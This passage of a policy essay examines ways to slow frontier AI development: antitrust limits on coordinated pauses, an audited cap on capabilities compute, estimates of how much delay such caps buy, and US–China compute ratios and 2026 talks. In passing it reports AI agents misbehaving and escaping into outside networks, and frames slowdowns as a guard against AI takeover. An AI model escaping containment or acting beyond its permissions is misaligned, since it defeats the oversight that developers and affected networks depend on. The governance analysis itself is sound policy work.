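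He thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with the developers. It might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that began only when a model failed a safety test. The safety-test condition is more persuasive than the argument about harm. People who cross a badly designed bridge have usually not hired the engineer either, yet the society still lost its case. But the society had banned price competition on every project, safe or unsafe, whereas developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a test.

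Few companies would want to be the first to defend a pause agreement in court. Customers could bring class actions, and a developer that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused. A friendly federal administration could decline to prosecute, but state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to discourage agreements that courts might eventually have upheld.

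### Permission from the government

The quicker remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. The agencies could issue new guidelines describing the kind of pause they would judge under the rule of reason. This would reassure developers about federal enforcement, but a state or customer could still sue.

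Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and also the least likely to come soon. If a statute required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would largely work this way, since a government agency would decide which models to block. It would also bring AI closer to the 1922 arrangement, in which governments set the limits and builders had to comply.

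Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with strict conditions rather than a general exemption for AI companies, because the industry is already concentrated and a loose exemption would protect ordinary collusion. An American exemption would have no force abroad, so a pause that included foreign developers might also need approval under other countries' competition laws.

### The 2023 scheme and what exists of it

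Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early plan for developers to pause together in 2023. Felstead calls it the most developed one. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
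5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Such a pause starts from evidence about a particular model, so nobody has to agree in advance on a date or a number of operations. It also leaves unrelated work alone, which should make it less disruptive than a general halt. It is weakest at the third step, in which a company has to stop because its competitor's model failed a test.

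Alaga and Schuett described several versions, and their legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment, unless the commitment comes from a law.

| Version | Legal risk | Nearest equivalent by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's six-week delay |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | High, with a risk of per se illegality | None |
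| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | Outside assessors at OpenAI, without a shared trigger |
| The law requires developers to pause | Very low | None in the United States, though Amodei has proposed a law |

Felstead points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify, verification and penalties for cheating, and that each of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

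Companies have separately adopted parts of the first two steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features found in developers' policies, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its highest threshold, Critical, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Anthropic, however, has dropped its promise to pause alone.

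The release of OpenAI's Astra model shows how far the industry is from the third step. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and confirmed on 1 September that it had. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, that finding could have counted as a failed test, and developers with similar models would then have stopped too. Instead, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released Astra within days.

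The companies are a little closer to having a shared auditor. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. METR has also studied Anthropic's models, so one evaluator now knows something about both companies. But a bad result at OpenAI would not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

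OpenAI wants to go further. In October its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures, and promised detailed proposals. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

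It does suggest a measure called perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls the "closest approximation of model IQ". An inspector with access to a finished model could calculate it on an agreed set of texts, which is an advantage over training compute. But reinforcement learning, which OpenAI halted in the summer, can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. If the developers agreed on these limits among themselves, without legal backing, they would also be making the sort of agreement that Felstead considers most exposed to prosecution.

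## Moving compute from research to customers

A developer that stops training still pays for its idle chips, which customers are waiting to use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a slowdown that would keep those chips in use. Each frontier developer would publish an audited account of how it divides its compute, then limit the share it uses to make models more capable. Most of the freed chips would go to inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests.

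Almost any slowdown would need the audit, because a developer could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Even Amodei's waiting period would need auditors who knew which models were running where.

### Recording every job

The audit starts with a database of every job on a company's chips. For a research job, the company would log who ran it, the code and data, the type of chip, the hours, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's job, it would log the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether any of that text later went into training. It would also keep a transcript, unless it had promised the customer not to.

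Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training, algorithm experiments, data preparation, and the company's use of its own models for any of these. They admit they cannot draw the line precisely. They mainly want to ensure that permitted work cannot produce large gains in capability.

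A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so the company would convert its chip hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip did three times as much work as an H100, 1,000 hours on it would count as 3,000. The company would have to publish these ratios, because it could understate its research compute by setting the ratio too low for its research chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similar audit for cloud providers, based on counting operations. The provider calculates each customer's total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they were in use, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The auditor then checks the total against logs and billing records. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, so a thousand of them running at half that speed would perform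 about 9 × 10²² operations a day. Counting hours instead doesn't require estimating the fraction of peak speed achieved.

About every two weeks, the company would publish its totals, method and likely error, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research. It would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project, though someone would still have to recognise it. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first attach it to the safety framework that California requires, and later to financial filings, where a false statement is riskier for the company.

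*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects that frontier developers already track compute carefully to control costs, and that the hard part is sorting it by purpose. Anthropic's share-offering documents support the second point. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economist's model of how a developer should divide its chips, reports that the company plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety relies on one week of best-effort labels.

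### From two-thirds to a fifth

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented developer. The table gives percentages of its compute.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Customers' work reused for training | 2 | about 1 |
| Serving customers, other work | 19 | 51 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
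| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The published figures differ slightly. Capabilities research falls from 66 per cent to 20 in the preview image on the proposal's website, and from 64 to 19 in the charts in the copy Larsen and Dean (2026) posted on their group's blog. The difference is probably the customers' work that the company reuses for training. Adding it brings the first column to exactly 100. The second column adds up to 99 without it, so the table gives it as "about 1".

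Capabilities work's share of compute falls by 46 percentage points, which go to customers, safeguards and other research in proportion to their previous shares. Customers' capacity grows about 2.7 times.

The starting split between research and customers resembles Anthropic's. Gan calculates from the company's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 38 per cent in 2025. OpenAI may have less to move, since Epoch AI, which Gan cites, estimates that research and development made up about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025.

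### Where a year's delay comes from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most of the research on their successors and progress becomes extremely fast. The AI Futures Project usually measures it from when AI can fully automate coding to when it beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosion by a year.

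The group forecasts with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. In it, human researchers, AI researchers and computing experiments together produce better algorithms, and improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. A cap leaves less compute for experiments, AI researchers and the training runs that turn better algorithms into better models.

Simple arithmetic can explain much of the year's delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent reduces a developer's research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the developer's total compute quadruples every year, its research compute returns to its old level after about twelve and a half months, and then stays about a year behind where it would have been.

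Gan's published equations allow a closer check. In his central case, research speed rises with the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), so a quarter of the compute gives half the speed. The table shows the results of his equations for the same cut, assuming that an explosion at full speed would last 18 months.

| Exponent | Delay if compute quadruples yearly | Delay if compute stays constant |
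|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 59 months |

A year is therefore plausible but towards the top of the range if compute keeps growing this fast. Fourfold growth may be too high. Gan chose it as an illustration. He notes that Anthropic's compute spending recently grew at that rate, but Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers. The check also isn't fully independent, because he took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's own example.

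*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the idea that growth in compute matters most. In its model, halving that growth halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. A one-off cut in research's share of compute would then delay progress without permanently slowing it. But the model rules out explosive progress from better software alone, the case that worries Dean and Larsen.

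Estimates of how much compute contributes now also differ. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a 15 per cent cap would roughly halve progress if labour stayed the same. If all the labour came from AI running on the capped chips, progress would fall to less than a quarter.

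Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable system, such as an international agreement.

### What an audit could miss

Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a developer reporting 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, which is two-fifths more than its allowance. By the simple arithmetic above, that would shorten the delay by about three months.

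They worry most about two loopholes, because a company can end up using either without anyone deciding to lie. One is to label capabilities research as something else. The other is to use compute outside the company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives the example of a developer that pays another firm to generate training data with AI. It would bar developers from buying such data or training on their customers' data.

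Leicht agrees that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but to him they also seem fairly easy to game. Executives could deceive the auditors too, or staff could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen still expect that companies required to publish the figures would check themselves, because chief executives and boards may want to be sure they are not lying.

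### Who would buy the extra capacity

A pause that leaves chips idle saves some electricity but brings in no money to pay for them. A treaty could cause larger losses, because the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, which would also end the revenue from existing models.

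In the invented market of 100, two companies with heavy committed spending each earned 15 by pausing together, and either could earn 50 by cheating. Suppose each could earn an extra 10 by selling the use of its research chips to new customers. Each would then earn 25 by keeping the agreement, and the gain from cheating would fall from 35 to 25, because a company that cheated would have to take those chips back from paying customers. If the new customers exist, reallocating the chips is therefore easier to sustain than leaving them idle.

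Customers would probably buy the extra capacity at first. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, and OpenAI had to turn away new subscribers in September. But selling 2.7 times as much capacity would be much harder, especially if every frontier developer tried at once. Gan cites estimates that a 1 per cent cut in the price of using language models raises usage by only slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. If the figure were 1.1 per cent, developers would have to cut prices by about 59 per cent to sell all their capacity, and their revenue would rise by only 9 per cent. If it were 2 per cent, which may be more realistic over several years, prices would fall by 39 per cent and revenue would rise by 64 per cent.

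Even a 9 per cent rise would have brought Anthropic an extra $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating loss. But most of the gain from cheaper AI would go to customers, and developers would still owe everything they had committed to spend.

Some research compute may not work well for serving customers. Anthropic warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and Gan suggests that compute built for training might be an example. In his model, chips that customers can't use add nothing to the value of the policy.

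Meta has already faced questions about demand. According to Leicht, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested moving more compute from research to inference. In July 2026 Meta raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to at least $130 billion. *Mark Zuckerberg's Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that Meta was spending "ahead of proven product demand".

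Earlier that month, Meta's shares had closed almost 9 per cent higher on a report that it planned to sell computing capacity to outsiders. They fell 4.9 per cent the next day as analysts asked whether the company had enough to spare and whether its own research would suffer, according to *扎克伯格承认：Meta AI智能体研发不及预期* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. An index of American chip companies fell by more than 5 per cent on each of those two days. Other news may have contributed, but investors in chipmakers worry about big buyers having more capacity than they need.

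### A share instead of a ceiling

The naval treaty saved money because it limited each power's total tonnage of capital ships. A cap on the share of compute used for research does not limit total compute, so a developer can double its research compute by doubling its compute for everything else too. A naval treaty written this way would have let a government start another battleship whenever it had built enough cruisers.

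Construction might still slow down. Under a 15 per cent cap, a developer must add nearly six chips for other uses for every chip it adds for capabilities research. If customers will pay for those six, the developer has a good reason to keep building. Otherwise, research becomes very expensive. A developer could also be reluctant to make its easiest savings, by giving up costly short-term contracts, because that would shrink its research allowance. Growth in the number of chips is fixed in Gan's model, so the model can't show whether construction would slow down.

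A limit on the amount of research compute would avoid this problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a developer approaches that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. Under a fixed cap, the delay would keep growing because new data centres would not increase the amount of research allowed.

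A percentage cap also favours whoever owns the most chips. Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and spends 40 per cent on capabilities research, while a rival has 60 units and spends 70 per cent. The rival does slightly more research, 42 units against 40. Under a 15 per cent cap, the rival would be limited to 9 units and the larger developer to 15. Anthropic has put an unusually large share of its compute into research, so it would have more to lose than Google, which can use its chips for its search engine and cloud customers. A new developer with few customers would do worst, unless the rule exempted it or it could rent out its chips.

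### The August alternatives

Three months before Dean and Larsen's plan, the AI Futures Project had put forward four ways to slow American developers.

| Option | Example | Effect on revenue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | Sales of existing models continue | Companies may stockpile data for later |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | More capacity to sell | Gains most of its time while models are weaker |
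| Older models for research | AI helpers at least nine months old | New models can go on sale immediately | Auditors must recognise AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Depends on the assessors | Relies on their judgement |

The minimum shares come closest to the November plan but are much stricter, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities research. The group assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of capabilities research would. It avoided having to decide what counts as safety research by requiring the company to publish nearly all of it, so that any capabilities work hidden there would help its rivals too. In November Dean and Larsen went back to classifying the jobs, which protects trade secrets better but makes the audit depend on the hardest distinction to draw.

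Requiring researchers to use older models would slow progress less at first and more later, when the group thinks extra time is more valuable. Two of the group's members, elifland and romeo, think compute caps are about as good or slightly better (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, LessWrong, 2026). Ideally, they would combine the two, with the cap slowing research immediately and the age rule becoming the main constraint as models improve.

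The group thinks a risk ceiling would be the best option if governments could run it well, because developers could go faster whenever they had made their models safe. But the suggested level is alarmingly high. If three developers each ran a 1 per cent risk a month, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months would be about 42 per cent. A hostile government could also lean on the assessors to punish a company it disliked. The company would struggle to prove bias, but could contest a count of chip-hours much more easily.

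## The United States, China and the question of ratios

A cap on the share of compute used for research favours the company with the most chips, and a limit agreed between countries would likewise favour the country with the most. In 1922 Japan accepted 60 per cent of American capital ship tonnage in exchange for a freeze on Pacific bases. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty as soon as the terms allowed. China is estimated to have between a tenth and a sixth of American computing capacity, so freezing both countries at their present strength would give it a far worse ratio than Japan's.

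### How far ahead the United States is

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) gave 10 to 1. A year later Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated roughly 7 to 1, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, used about 9 to 1. The estimates probably differ more because of how chips are counted than because of any trend, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips China has.

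The gap between the largest sites may be wider. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the biggest in the world, a ratio of about 1 to 14. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

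The lead in finished models is much shorter. Wang puts it at six to nine months, and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. In October Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

China can stay this close with a ninth of America's compute partly because several rival companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Chinese companies also learn from American ones, often through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

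### What a ratio could apply to

Installed chips would be the closest equivalent to a navy's total tonnage. Negotiators would have to convert chips of different speeds to a common unit, then decide which country's total each chip counted towards. A warship belonged to one navy, but a Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country's data centre. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in November 2026. Counting chips by location would leave those rented abroad out of China's total, while counting them by user would require inspectors to have the cloud companies' customer records.

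Under a limit on new data-centre power, such as the one in the Continuations post, equal allowances would not give the two countries equal compute. If Chinese chips did half as much work per watt, the United States would gain twice as much capacity from the same allowance. China might still prefer this rule, because it looks equal and because better Chinese chips would close the gap without a new negotiation.

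The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same ceiling on a training run for every country. Unequal ceilings set by a ratio would be hard to get accepted, because they would openly allow one country to build models that the other could not. An equal ceiling treats the United States and China alike in the most visible respect, while leaving the United States with more chips for experiments, customers and the military. Both governments might find that easier to accept than a ratio of chips, though Chinese negotiators could certainly work out that they were conceding an advantage in chips.

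### Nine to one under different rules

Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. The table shows the most compute each could have after five years under several rules.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at present levels | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| Each adds 10% of its starting stock every year | 135 | 15 | 9 to 1 |
| Each adds 10 units every year | 140 | 60 | 2.3 to 1 |
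| The United States stops, and China may reach 60% of its level | 90 | 54 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Both may have up to 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 to 1 |

A proportional cap keeps the ratio at 9 to 1, but the gap widens from 80 units to 120. With equal additions, China's capacity grows sixfold while America's grows by little more than half. Even a limit of 60 per cent of American capacity, the ratio Japan found humiliating, would give China more than five times its present capacity, so this time the Americans would be the ones to object.

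China might not be able to get enough chips to use its full allowance. If it could make or buy only 3 units a year, equal allowances would leave it with 25 units after five years, against 140 for the United States. American companies would reach the limit in the first year, while Chinese companies might never reach it. The United States could fairly complain that the cap was formally equal but restrained only one side. In 1921, by contrast, the United States, Britain and Japan all had building programmes to give up.

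An equal cap on the size of training runs would still let the United States carry out more of them. If a run of the largest permitted size occupied one unit for a month, the United States could carry out 90 at once and China 10. The largest runs in both countries would be the same size, but American developers could test nine times as many ideas. Since better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, the United States would probably still have the best model under the cap.

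### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In an article for the research group Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds and asks only whether it would endanger American security. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI. He concludes that the United States can do this without endangering its security, because its main advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

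More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese developer does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This almost exactly matches Gan's central case, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute. Under that rule, the American developer could cut its research compute to 29 per cent of the present level and match the Chinese developer's speed. If it kept twice the Chinese developer's research compute, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and free 43 per cent of its present research compute for safety and security.

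The same figures can be used to test the 15 per cent cap that Dean and Larsen propose. Suppose the American company has 3.5 units of compute and the Chinese company has 1, and the Chinese company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example. Under the cap, the American company would have about 0.53 units for research and the Chinese company 0.64, so the American company would move at roughly nine-tenths of its rival's speed. A 20 per cent cap would put it slightly ahead. Parrack's argument therefore supports a slowdown of about this size, but not a much stricter one lasting for years.

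He argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, as workers in the economy or in the armed forces. He adds that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left for other uses. That ratio is correct if American companies together match China's research compute. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, China would have 0.5 units left and the United States 8.5. If three American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would be 15.

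Parrack also doubts that going at full speed is the fastest way to make progress. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A slower company might have avoided some of this. A lead is also worth little if spies can steal a model's weights, so he would use the time gained by slowing down to improve security.

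He considers three ways his argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 2.25 against a single Chinese project's 1, and would move about 1.5 times as fast. Each company would still have a lead, though a Chinese government project might also gather the country's best researchers.

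Export controls might also fail. If better access to chips tripled China's compute, the leading American company's advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and its research would be only about 8 per cent faster. This seems the most serious of the three objections because the compute gap that is supposed to make pacing safe depends partly on a policy China is working hard to evade.

The third possibility is that the United States slows down too much and loses its lead by accident. It could reduce that risk by setting its research compute at some multiple of China's, but it would need a good estimate of Chinese compute. Published estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute range from 6 to 10.

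### Whether China would accept second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", so that it can agree not to use it in exchange for both countries agreeing to pace AI development. The obvious thing to throttle is China's access to chips.

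That argument assumes a permanent ratio, but a treaty could start near the present ratio and let China catch up on a schedule. If the United States stayed at 90 units, China would need to grow by about 25 per cent a year to get there from 10 in ten years. The London treaty of 1930 did the opposite for heavy cruisers, setting a ratio that favoured Japan at first and was due to fall as the Americans finished their ships. However, a schedule that ended in parity would require Washington to give up its lead, which no American official has offered to do.

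Chinese officials have not discussed ratios in public, and China's government has shown no wish to slow AI down, though it worries about the technology. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for pacing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the phrase "seize the commanding heights", a goal for science and technology in China's latest five-year plan, and cites an official Chinese paper of 2021 on military AI, which warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation.

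Suspicion of American motives is common. Forlini reports that Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" and an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another way of containing China. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in which the columnist pointed out to a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

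These suspicions resemble Japan's in the 1930s, but Beijing has less reason than Japan had in 1921 to think it would lose an unlimited race. Japan's leaders knew then that their country could not keep up with American shipyards, and trying to was taking almost a third of the budget. China's developers are catching up in models with far less compute.

### Pressure and its limits

Several Americans think China is more likely to negotiate when the United States is in a strong position. Anthropic, in a post describing two possible versions of 2028, argued that the United States was most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it had first tightened export controls to protect its compute advantage. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails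 to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The naval case gives this view some support, since Harding intended to pursue the naval arms race in earnest if the Washington conference failed.

Thorbecke argues against using AI safety in this way. She wants the two governments to keep the talks separate from economic disputes, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She would settle for each side learning enough about the other's fears and precautions that suspicion no longer justifies reckless speed. Washington has often invoked national security to restrict Chinese companies, so Beijing would see a new threat made in the name of safety as another attempt to do so. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds AI of roughly human ability wins. Anyone who believes this has little reason to relax the controls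 in exchange for a promise.

The main practical difficulty with Goldstein and Salib's plan is that China has no assurance a pacing deal would end American restrictions on chip sales. A threat works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. The United States already has these restrictions in place, and officials defend them as a way to stay ahead. Hughes offered to scrap thirty American ships. An equivalent American offer today would have to include a definite relaxation of chip controls or a definite limit on American developers, and preferably both.

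China also has to want what the United States withholds. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that there was a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were building their own supply. Threatening to stop H200 sales would therefore achieve little. But he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind, in which case the newest chips and rented computing abroad would still be valuable to them.

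### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The presidents met three times between May and November. At the Beijing summit in May, their delegations discussed guardrails for AI, and Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Thorbecke said the talks planned for the autumn would end a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety.

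The prospects for a slowdown were poor before Xi arrived in Washington. Altman suggested that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted by Forlini, thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue about frontier models. But he thought an agreement was "a long way" off because the two sides hadn't even settled which models to test or how to test them.

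Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, covers AI in its seventh item. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version is nearly identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

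Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel restrains development or has any means of enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, and they can still be useful. If an American agent escaped into Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

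Before the third meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that none of this committed either country to slow down. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions.

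Trump and Xi then talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

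The next day Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation using AI should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit training, chips or data centres, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the site is a news aggregator, and its report may be a loose description of the military understanding. It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the AI dialogue as planned.

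| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on guardrails and misuse by non-state groups | Any limit on development |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Enforcement, verification or a slowdown |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Limits on training, chips or data centres |

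The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so tariffs may well take up most of the meeting. George Chen, a consultant Ng quotes, expects both sides to start with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade.

### A lead as a condition for talks

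No American official seems to have made an American lead in AI a formal condition for talking to China. In May, Bessent said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that China was interested in talks because of it. In June, he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). After the White House meeting that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

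The US lead limits what the Trump administration might sign more than whom it will meet. The administration could accept an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, and perhaps an equal cap on training runs if it was confident of staying ahead under the cap. It would have to reject equal chip totals, and probably equal additions. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject anything that permanently keeps it in second place. If both assessments are right, no permanent ratio of chips can satisfy the two governments, and negotiators would have to look for a short fixed term or for limits that apply equally to both.

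### A slowdown without China

Some supporters of pacing would have the United States slow its own companies even without a treaty. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons. China might follow, because it also wants AI to be safe. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead, and the experience of auditing its own companies would help if a treaty became possible later. Domestic pacing would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American ideas to copy or steal.

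The group estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. If the American lead is six months, the middle of the group's range, this implies that China would advance at half its present speed without new American work to draw on. On the same assumption, if American progress fell to half speed, Chinese progress would fall to three-quarters of its present speed, and China would catch up in two years. If China did not depend on American work, it would catch up in six months under a halt and in one year if American progress fell to half speed.

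tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this dependence the central issue. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. They pay particular attention to distillation, because it may contribute a great deal and seems relatively easy to reduce. If American companies blocked it, a slowdown at home would cost less of the lead. At present China could go on copying existing American models for some time after a halt, so the estimates above may be slightly generous.

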